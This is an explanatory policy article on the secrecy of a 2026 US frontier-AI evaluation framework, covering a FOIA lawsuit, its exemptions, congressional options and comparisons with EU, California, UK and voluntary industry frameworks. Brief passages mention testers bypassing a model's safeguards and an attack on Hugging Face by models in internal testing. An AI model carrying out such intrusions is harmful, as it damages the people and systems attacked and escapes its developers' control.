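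Mingyan Liu adapted this idea to the June order in an October proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, which contractors run with government support. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and have worked with the agencies that run the benchmarking. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

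Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service before the government authorises it. The cloud company usually pays that assessor, a conflict of interest that Liu's version would avoid.

In the other half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, an applicant might have to run a water system and be able to store a model securely. A rural utility could then see which criteria it didn't meet, and a rejected company could ask which one it had failed. This half looks easier to adopt because it requires no access to classified tests and reveals no partner's name.

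Liu admits that assessors would add time and expense but considers both manageable because the centers already have defence contracts and suitable staff. Liu may be too optimistic about time. If an assessor needed ten days of a 30-day access window, officials would lose a third of it unless they and the assessor worked at the same time. The June order also provides no new money.

Independence is the harder problem, because a center might have to tell its own sponsor that the sponsor had set the threshold badly. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four of Liu's candidates, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that these centers depend on federal support and must have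 a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them. That relationship is supposed to help them give objective advice. Even so, an Energy Department national laboratory would be in a better position to criticize the threshold.

Civilian testers may also be under pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the administration had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, apparently CAISI under a new name, to report informally to a White House office. The story strengthens Liu's case for assessors outside the agencies, but it also suggests that formal separation would not be enough to protect them. A fixed contract and a right to report disagreements to Congress would make it harder for officials to pressure them.

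## Can anyone force the government to release the text?

A federal judge can order an agency to release a record that it has no legal ground to withhold, and Congress can require publication by law. Neither is known to have done so for the August framework. The most direct attempt so far is *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, which Protect Democracy filed in the federal district court in Washington on September 1, 2026. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold every page it had found. The outcome will probably depend on the government's claim that the text is classified, because its other arguments look weak for a finished document that companies have already seen.

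### Six requests, narrowed to four

FOIA covers agency records, and not every White House office counts as an agency. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the act does not cover the president's immediate staff. ONCD's *FOIA and Legal* states that the office does not process requests for the White House Office, a separate body. A copy of the framework in the chief of staff's files is therefore probably out of reach, but ONCD's own copy is not.

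On August 7, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls). Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six items. Three cover the August framework's full text, the companies taking part in it or considered for it, and its legal authority. The other three cover the terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE.

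GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the White House announced on July 14, collects reports of flaws from many industries and ranks them for repair. The White House did not name any participating companies or publish the scheme's terms or legal basis. The scheme relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share information about threats. That act was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it, and a senior official admitted at the launch that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The deadline gave Protect Democracy a reason to ask for a fast answer, because Congress was about to vote on the protections without knowing how the scheme worked.

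None of the four requests went to the NSA, although it was one of the three bodies Trump told to design the framework. Leaving the agency out may have helped the requesters, because a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities.

The agencies were slow to respond. ONCD wrote on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. ONCD's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) partly supports this, showing a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year, even though the office processed 110 and received only 13. Still, the document was seven pages long and officials had presented it to companies two weeks earlier, so it can't have been hard to find. Protect Democracy says the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request. The science office asked Protect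 Democracy to submit the request another way, and the group sent it again on August 25.

When the group sued a week later, it also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish their searches by September 15 and either produce the records or justify withholding them by September 30. The group argued that the records lose their value within weeks, since each new model goes through the review under rules that outsiders cannot examine in time. It also cited people who had their own decisions to make, including California legislators, who were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

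Protect Democracy asked the judge for an injunction to enforce the law's timetable. The injunction would have made the agencies answer sooner, but they could still have claimed exemptions.

The science office then quickly answered with 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI, received them from Protect Democracy and described them on September 15. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that officials had blacked out nearly everything. About all he could learn was that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

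Also on September 15, the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. According to Bot Mutiny, these are:

- the text of the August framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents that identify the trusted partners
- records that identify the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

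The group narrowed its request, as requesters often do to get a faster reply, and no longer asks for a list of the developers that take part in the framework or of the companies in GOLD EAGLE. Even if it wins completely, the public might learn which developers are involved only from the addresses on their correspondence.

### The reply of October 30

The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, The Information reported. The government's reply, a letter and a Vaughn index, covers all four defendants. A Vaughn index describes each record an agency withholds and names the exemption it claims.

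| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about cleared trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold, Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal government deliberations and legal advice. The government also said it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the 60 pages.

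The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Officials may never have given companies written terms, which would be surprising for a scheme that handles unpatched flaws, or the search may have missed them. Protect Democracy can challenge the search separately from the exemptions, and a judge who finds the search inadequate can order another.

The only record the government offers on legal authority is a draft of an order that Trump had not yet signed, written more than two months before officials finished the framework. If the search was thorough, nobody in the four offices wrote down a legal basis for the framework itself.

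The legal argument starts with an agency's index. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado summarised the usual rules in a case about a request to the Justice Department. The judge decides afresh whether an agency may withhold a record, reads the exemptions narrowly, and puts the burden of proof on the agency. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's claims as of November 6, and no later one has been reported.

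### Can a text be unclassified in August and classified in October?

Exemption 1 applies only if the information is "in fact properly classified" under the classification rules President Obama issued in a 2009 executive order. An official with the power to classify must find that the information belongs to a listed category, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of important systems, and that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage.

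The White House official's August 3 remark implied that the framework was unclassified, and Protect Democracy filed its request four days later. If the text was unclassified on August 3, someone must have classified it before October 30, probably after the request arrived.

The 2009 order lets officials classify a document after a FOIA request comes in, provided the government has not already released it to the public. They must do so document by document, and the head of the agency, a deputy or another designated senior official must take part or direct the work. The order also forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, restrain competition or delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. Protect Democracy can therefore press the government to state who classified the framework and when. A date after August 7 wouldn't defeat the government's claim that the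 framework is classified, but it would make a judge more curious about why it was classified.

The government has reasonable answers, the best being that the August remark was not a decision about classification. An unnamed official was speaking to a reporter in general terms and may not have known the document's status. Judges rarely let a press quotation override a sworn statement from an official with the power to classify. The order also lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. A description of the steps in a review, where the model is kept and who logs in might reveal something of that kind to a foreign intelligence service.

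Showing the text to companies did not necessarily undermine the government's claim that it is classified, because people with security clearances may read classified documents. The leading developers sell to national security agencies and presumably employ some people with clearances. But if anyone at the August 4 briefing lacked a clearance, then either officials showed classified text to someone who was not allowed to see it, or the text was not classified at the time.

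The claim is even harder to defend for the 28 messages. The index describes 27 of them as emails to AI companies and one as a Commerce Department letter. Officials are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email, so the government would need to show that it used a secure system or explain why it classified the messages after sending them.

According to Bot Mutiny, the government's letter warns of "grave damage to national security". The 2009 order has three levels of classification, based on whether disclosure could be expected to cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". The letter's phrase doesn't quite match any of them, so it's unclear how secret the framework is supposed to be.

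Another rule in the order makes it harder to withhold all seven pages under Exemption 1. Whoever classifies a document must normally mark each portion, usually each paragraph, with its classification level. Unless every paragraph is classified, the marks show which paragraphs the exemption doesn't cover. Some of the text presumably repeats the June order, which anyone can read in the Federal Register.

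Even so, this is the government's strongest ground. Judges give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements about national security, and judges in Washington generally ask only whether the predicted harm is logical or plausible. Protect Democracy says it does not want the classified benchmarks. That should help it in any dispute over individual paragraphs, but it would help much less if a senior official swore that the procedure itself reveals how the NSA works.

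### A law about threat information

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold information that another statute protects, if that statute either leaves the agency no choice or sets particular criteria for withholding. A statute passed since late 2009 must also cite the exemption by name. The government relies on the same 2015 information-sharing act that supports GOLD EAGLE, and the act meets these formal conditions.

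The disclosure clause in the act covers "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures" shared with the federal government under it. An indicator is, roughly, information that describes an attack or a weakness, and a defensive measure is something used on a computer system to detect or stop a threat. For example, the clause clearly covers a utility's report to the government of a flaw in its control software.

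Officials wrote the August framework and showed it to companies, rather than receiving it from them. The government could reply that the definition of a defensive measure includes a "procedure", that the framework contains procedures for storing models securely, and that three companies contributed edits. That argument might apply to a paragraph that a company supplied about protecting its systems. It is difficult to see how it applies to a definition of which models to submit, or to the steps for asking officials whether a model is covered.

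Customer lists also fit poorly, because a bank's name doesn't describe an attack or a defence. Exemption 4 gives the 28 messages better protection.

The act's expiry date probably doesn't matter here. If Congress let the act lapse on September 30, a clause in it would still protect information companies had shared before then.

The government may have added Exemption 3 partly because it can cover a whole document. In a case about export-control records, summarised by FOIA Advisor, a judge held that agencies need not separate out the harmless parts of a record they properly withhold under this exemption. If the judge in Washington agreed, the government could keep all seven pages secret without defending each paragraph. But it would first have to show that the act covers the document, and its argument for that is thin.

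Exemptions 1 and 3 often succeed or fail together. According to the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), the judge in a 2025 case against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that both exemptions raised the same question, whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The statute in that case protected intelligence sources and methods, so it overlapped with the reasons for classification. The 2015 act protects something different, so the government will have to win the two arguments separately.

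### Can a finished text be deliberative?

Exemption 5 protects memos and letters within or between agencies that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. It includes several privileges, and the government mentions three in its letter: deliberative process, presidential communications, and attorney-client. The deliberative process privilege lets officials argue candidly before they decide. It covers only documents that come before a decision and are part of the discussion leading to it.

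The leading case is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears wanted memos in which the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board told regional offices whether to bring a case against an employer or union. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memos that decided against bringing a case, because each was the agency's final decision. It let the board withhold memos that ordered a case to go ahead, because the litigation was still to come. Under this reasoning, an agency may keep its debates private but must disclose the working law it applies to people.

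The August framework looks like working law. An official announced that it was complete, colleagues presented it to the companies that were supposed to use it, and officials went on clearing trusted partners until at least September 17. The federal appeals court in Washington considered a similar situation in *Public Citizen v. OMB* (2010), which concerned White House budget office documents about which agencies could write to Congress without its review. The government argued that the documents came before later decisions, but the court answered that using a policy to make future decisions does not by itself make the policy a draft.

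The government's best reply comes from *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), in which the Supreme Court let two agencies withhold draft opinions on protected species, even though the agencies had never produced final versions. The Court held that the question was whether the agency treated the document as its final view. The government could quote Forlini, who called the text the "current draft" on the day of the briefing, and the companies that expected it to keep changing. But almost every policy changes eventually, so if officials apply the July 31 version to developers, a plan to write another version does not make it a draft.

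*Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001) raises a different objection, that the record may not be internal. Native American tribes had sent the Interior Department their views on how to divide scarce water in the Klamath River basin, and the department treated the documents as internal. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the tribes were seeking water for themselves at the expense of others who wanted it.

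The three AI companies that edited the framework were in a similar position, because they had their own interests to protect and their rivals had no chance to comment. Still, agencies wrote the final text, so *Klamath* alone probably wouldn't take it outside Exemption 5. The ruling is a much stronger argument for releasing the companies' joint edits. The narrowed request doesn't seem to cover those edits, but anyone could file a new one. The companies might then argue that their comments are confidential business information.

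The August 4 briefing weakens the government's claim of privilege more directly. In 1997, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the White House had lost its privilege over particular documents it had voluntarily shown to outsiders. Officials didn't let the companies at the briefing take copies, which helps the government argue that it tried to preserve confidentiality. But the privilege exists to protect discussion among officials, and these companies are the ones the policy is meant to govern. A claim of attorney-client privilege has the same weakness.

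*Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013) deals with the remaining privilege, which covers communications between a president and close advisers. The center had asked for an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama signed in 2010. The government had published a summary and circulated the full text among agencies, but refused to release the text to the public. Judge Ellen Huvelle read the directive in private and found that it revealed nothing about how Obama had reached his decision. She ordered its release and criticised the government for, in effect, governing by "secret law".

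On this point, Protect Democracy's case looks even stronger than the 2013 case over Obama's directive. Agencies wrote the August framework to carry out a public order, Trump isn't known to have signed it, and its readers include private companies, whereas Obama's directive stayed inside the government. But Obama's directive was unclassified, and the government now disputes that the August framework is unclassified.

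Since 2016, an agency that relies on Exemption 5 has also had to show a reasonably foreseeable harm from releasing the particular record. A general statement that officials need to speak freely is not enough. An agency would struggle to explain how publishing the final rules would discourage officials from arguing about the next version, since the drafts and comments would stay private.

Protect Democracy will probably not get the May 24 draft order. The draft came before Trump's decision, he signed a later text, and the draft reportedly includes discussion with government lawyers. In 2014 the Washington appeals court let the Justice Department withhold a legal opinion about FBI surveillance because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own policy. Without the draft, Protect Democracy may learn nothing from the suit about the framework's legal basis.

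### What a judge might order

The 28 messages are likely to stay secret at least in part. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), business information counts as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private, and the exemption applies most clearly when the government also promised to keep it private. Customer lists easily meet that test. But the messages must contain more than customers' names, such as the recipient, the date and perhaps the model or the conditions of access. A judge could order officials to black out the customers' names and release the rest, which would show which developers were dealing with the government.

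A partial release is also the most plausible result for the framework. The judge can ask for a fuller explanation and read the seven pages in private, paragraph by paragraph, which would take an afternoon. Passages about the classified threshold or secure storage would probably stay blacked out, but the government would find it harder to withhold the steps a developer follows and the definition of a covered model.

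Agencies sometimes withhold too much. In an earlier case against the CIA, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Protect Democracy has sued, found that the agency was withholding 19 documents in full even though they were already public. The plaintiff had filed versions of them on the court's docket, and the CIA had not acknowledged it. The judge ordered the agency to produce the documents with a new index justifying any remaining redactions. Protect Democracy can't repeat that tactic unless someone publishes the framework, because it has no copy to file and leaks to reporters don't count as official disclosure.

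A lawsuit can also take years. The CIA case began in 2020, and the judge ruled on the withheld documents in September 2024. A dispute about 60 pages should go faster, but the government can appeal an order to release them and ask to keep them secret during the appeal. Ordinary requests can be slow too. Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

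If Protect Democracy wins, the judge will order the government to give the text to Protect Democracy, not to post it for everyone. The Washington appeals court set that limit in 2017. It matters little here, because the group put the October letter online and would surely do the same with the framework.

### What Congress can demand

FOIA's exemptions let agencies withhold information from the public, but the act expressly gives them no authority to withhold it from Congress. The limits on Congress's access are mostly political, and they affect members of the minority party most.

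In early August, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff wrote to the administration (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They asked for an unclassified explanation of its policy on frontier models within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and urged it to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators wrote again to ask about industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The answer also matters for the lawsuit, because a fuller account of the companies' edits would help show whether the drafting was really internal.

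Officials can ignore such letters without breaking a law. A committee can issue a subpoena, but that normally takes the chair or a majority vote. In June, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had to ask its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, to hold a hearing where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would testify about AI policy, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Control of the subpoena power could change in January 2027, when the party that wins each chamber in the November 2026 elections takes over its committees.

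A 1928 law lets any five members of the Senate's homeland security committee, or any seven of the House oversight committee, demand information from an executive agency on matters within the committee's remit. Members of the minority party could try using it to get the text from the Treasury, which helped design the framework. It's uncertain whether a court would enforce the demand. In 2020, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let House members sue over a refusal, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

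Even a subpoena can take years to enforce if the White House resists. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't hear from him until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Committees often settle for reading a document in private, which would help lawmakers write a bill but wouldn't make the text public. A member who obtained the text could read it into the record, since the Constitution protects what members say in Congress from lawsuits and prosecution. However, colleagues could discipline a member who disclosed classified material.

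Legislation would be more reliable than a subpoena. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that was still a long way from agreement in October. Neither is known to require publication of the August framework. Congress could add that requirement in a single sentence to either bill, or to an annual defence or spending bill that the president would be reluctant to veto.

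Congress similarly ordered the White House budget office to post online the documents that tell agencies how fast they may spend their money. The office took the site down in 2025, and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington and Protect Democracy sued. According to *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. OMB* (Elsheikh, Alpert and Vayda, 2025), a judge ordered the office on July 21 to post the information, and the appeals court refused on August 9 to suspend the order. On September 19, the plaintiffs asked the judge to enforce the order.

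A specific duty to publish thus led to a court order within months, much faster than in the CIA case. But the appeals court relied on Congress's superior power over federal spending, and the president has a stronger claim to control national security information. A law requiring publication of the framework would almost certainly exempt classified passages. The government could then withhold the text by making the same claim it is now making under Exemption 1, unless Congress also required officials to write an unclassified version.

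## How do other frameworks handle publication?

Other frameworks for frontier AI became public without a lawsuit. The European Union, California and the White House itself have published texts that cover some of the same topics as the August framework. American and British testing bodies announce that developers have agreed to testing, but do not publish the detailed terms. The table compares six of these arrangements with the August framework, which is in the last row.

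| Case | Open drafting? | Public text? | Participants named? | Public threshold? | Stated start date? | Published results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with three public drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes, by computing power | Yes | Summaries at most |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, as a bill | Yes | No official list, but developers must publish | Yes, by computing power and revenue | Yes | Partly |
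| CAISI agreements | No | No | Yes | No | No | Sometimes, until June 2026 |
| UK testing arrangements | No | Only general statements | Mostly | No | No | Selectively |
| 2023 White House commitments | No | Yes | Yes | Only in words | Yes, immediately | By the companies |
| 2026 Joint Commitment | No | Yes | Yes | None reported | Not at first | No known duty |
| August framework | No | No | No | No | No | No |

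Readers may learn little from a framework even when it is public. The main text of the Joint Commitment fits on one page, and under the much longer EU Code, companies send most of their evidence to officials in confidence.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. A company can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency, copyright and systemic risk, according to a briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way.

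Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000. The European Commission released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, so outsiders could see what changed. For example, the second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third only listed it as a risk to consider. Access was unequal, because the leading developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised.

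The Code's strictest chapter, on safety and security, applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 such models from 12 developers. Outsiders can't always tell which models exceed the threshold, because many developers no longer disclose how much computing power they use. Signatories also set their own limits on how much risk they will accept, so two companies can both follow the Code and reach different decisions about similar models.

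The Commission names the signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Refusals were public too. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter. (A list of more than 180 signatories, mentioned in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, belongs to a different code, on AI-generated content.)

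The duties began on August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2, 2026, and will be able to do so for older models from August 2027. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

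Most of what the AI Office learns stays private. Signatories send it their safety frameworks and a report on each model, but must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European Commission says the office held technical compliance dialogues with providers during the year before its enforcement powers began. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with them. The public has no transcripts of officials questioning how a company was keeping its promises, although it can find out what those promises were.

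Confidentiality became a problem in the summer of 2026, when the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence" to what the group called the first autonomous intrusion on record. The AI Office may have been questioning the developer at the time, but because the procedure is confidential, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was.

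### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks but does not set up government testing before release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

Under SB 53, a company counts as a large frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under SB 53. The law doesn't require the state to publish a list of the companies it covers, so when a large company publishes no framework, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or has used too little computing power to be covered.

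A developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased model weights, and responds to safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. If it significantly changes its framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, so readers can compare versions and hold the company to its commitments.

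Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The description resembles a Vaughn index, but readers get it with the document instead of having to sue for it.

Two kinds of report are not published in full. Developers must confidentially report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary with identifying details removed. Developers must also assess the risks of models that they use internally. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments removed these assessments from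 the public disclosure rules. Developers now send summaries to the state in confidence. The risk that these assessments cover has since become real, as the attack on Hugging Face came from models in internal testing.

Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group mainly objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company could therefore publish a good framework and ignore it without the state finding out.

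SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they do about risk and government bodies are supposed to check it. A group of experts appointed by Newsom set out this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a long study of how to put it into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

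The study is a guide to implementing the law, not a test of whether companies have obeyed it. Singer and colleagues still had to discuss which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These are basic questions for a law that had been in force for ten months. They also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's sympathetic readers and its critics therefore have similar views on verification.

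The study lists its contributors and their new employers. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Readers can take these ties into account, but they can't do the same for the August framework because its authors remain unknown.

Singer and colleagues say SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Legislators there could borrow from it because its text was public.

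### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI's predecessor did not release the texts of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which covered "major new models", a phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders don't know what makes a model "major", how long testers have access to it, or what they can ask for if they find something alarming.

The agreements did not guarantee public results, but some appeared. In November 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later they published one on OpenAI's o1. The Sonnet report was not especially flattering to Anthropic, since the US testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available methods. Confidential terms evidently don't prevent useful publication when officials and the developer are both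 willing.

Goodwill proved a weak basis for publication in June 2026, when Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports. He didn't need to change a law or a published policy, and no outsider could point to a promise he had broken.

Developers sometimes reveal a little about government testing themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that red-teaming with partners, including CAISI and the British institute, had totalled 5,000 hours, Rijo reports. The total includes work with other partners, so readers can't tell how much of the testing the two governments did.

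### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's arrangements began at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government published a statement of intent on safety testing, which set no terms, and named the companies that had taken part in the session, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In April 2024 Politico reported that leading developers had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Because the statement and the names were public, reporters could ask each company whether it was doing what the government had described.

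The UK has also published memoranda of understanding with individual developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These are not legally binding and deal largely with economic growth and the use of AI in public services. They mention work with the AI Security Institute but don't explain how testing works. They are separate from the testing agreements, whose detailed terms remain private.

The institute has published a general account of its approach to testing. In early 2024 it said it would keep details of its methods confidential, so that developers could not manipulate the tests, and would publish only some of its results. In May 2024 it reported on five models from major developers, identifying them only by colours such as Red and Purple. The report included, for example, how well the models answered expert questions in chemistry and biology, but without the models' names, readers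 could not use it to choose a safer product.

The same month, the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to build and run many of its evaluations. Researchers anywhere can run their own tests with it, but the institute doesn't share its sensitive questions. The August framework lacks a practical compromise like this.

No published numerical threshold determines which models the institute tests. It gets access by agreement with companies and has no power to compel them. It is better known for openness than CAISI now is, but its openness also depends largely on choices officials could reverse.

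### The 2023 White House commitments

President Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Officials and companies negotiated the text privately, without a public comment period, but the White House published it along with the companies' names.

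The companies promised, among other things, to test models with internal and external red teams before release, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks. They also agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations. A company could leave out of these reports any details about dangerous capabilities that it thought irresponsible to disclose.

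The threshold was public but loose. Commitments about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Taken literally, this let a company that was catching up keep releasing powerful models outside those commitments, as long as each was slightly less powerful than a rival's. Because the threshold was public, readers could spot this gap immediately and ask the companies how they interpreted the phrase.

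According to the White House, the companies, including OpenAI and Google, were making their 2023 commitments immediately and intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Because the text is public, researchers have been able to score each company against it. The page disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025, as such pages normally do, but anyone can still read it through the National Archives.

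### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Trump White House used much the same method eight weeks after officials finished the August framework. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary text on safety controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers for AI.

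The drafting was private and quick. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea grew out of a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who had been sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The people who would have to follow the rules therefore wrote much of them, as they partly did with the August framework.

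This time, however, Trump posted the result on Truth Social the same day, with a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
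2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord leaves open a role for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism for companies that break it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but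 thinks other questions about frontier AI remain unanswered.

The text originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published deadlines that evening. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards must follow by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board oversight is softer, since companies only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that January date, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

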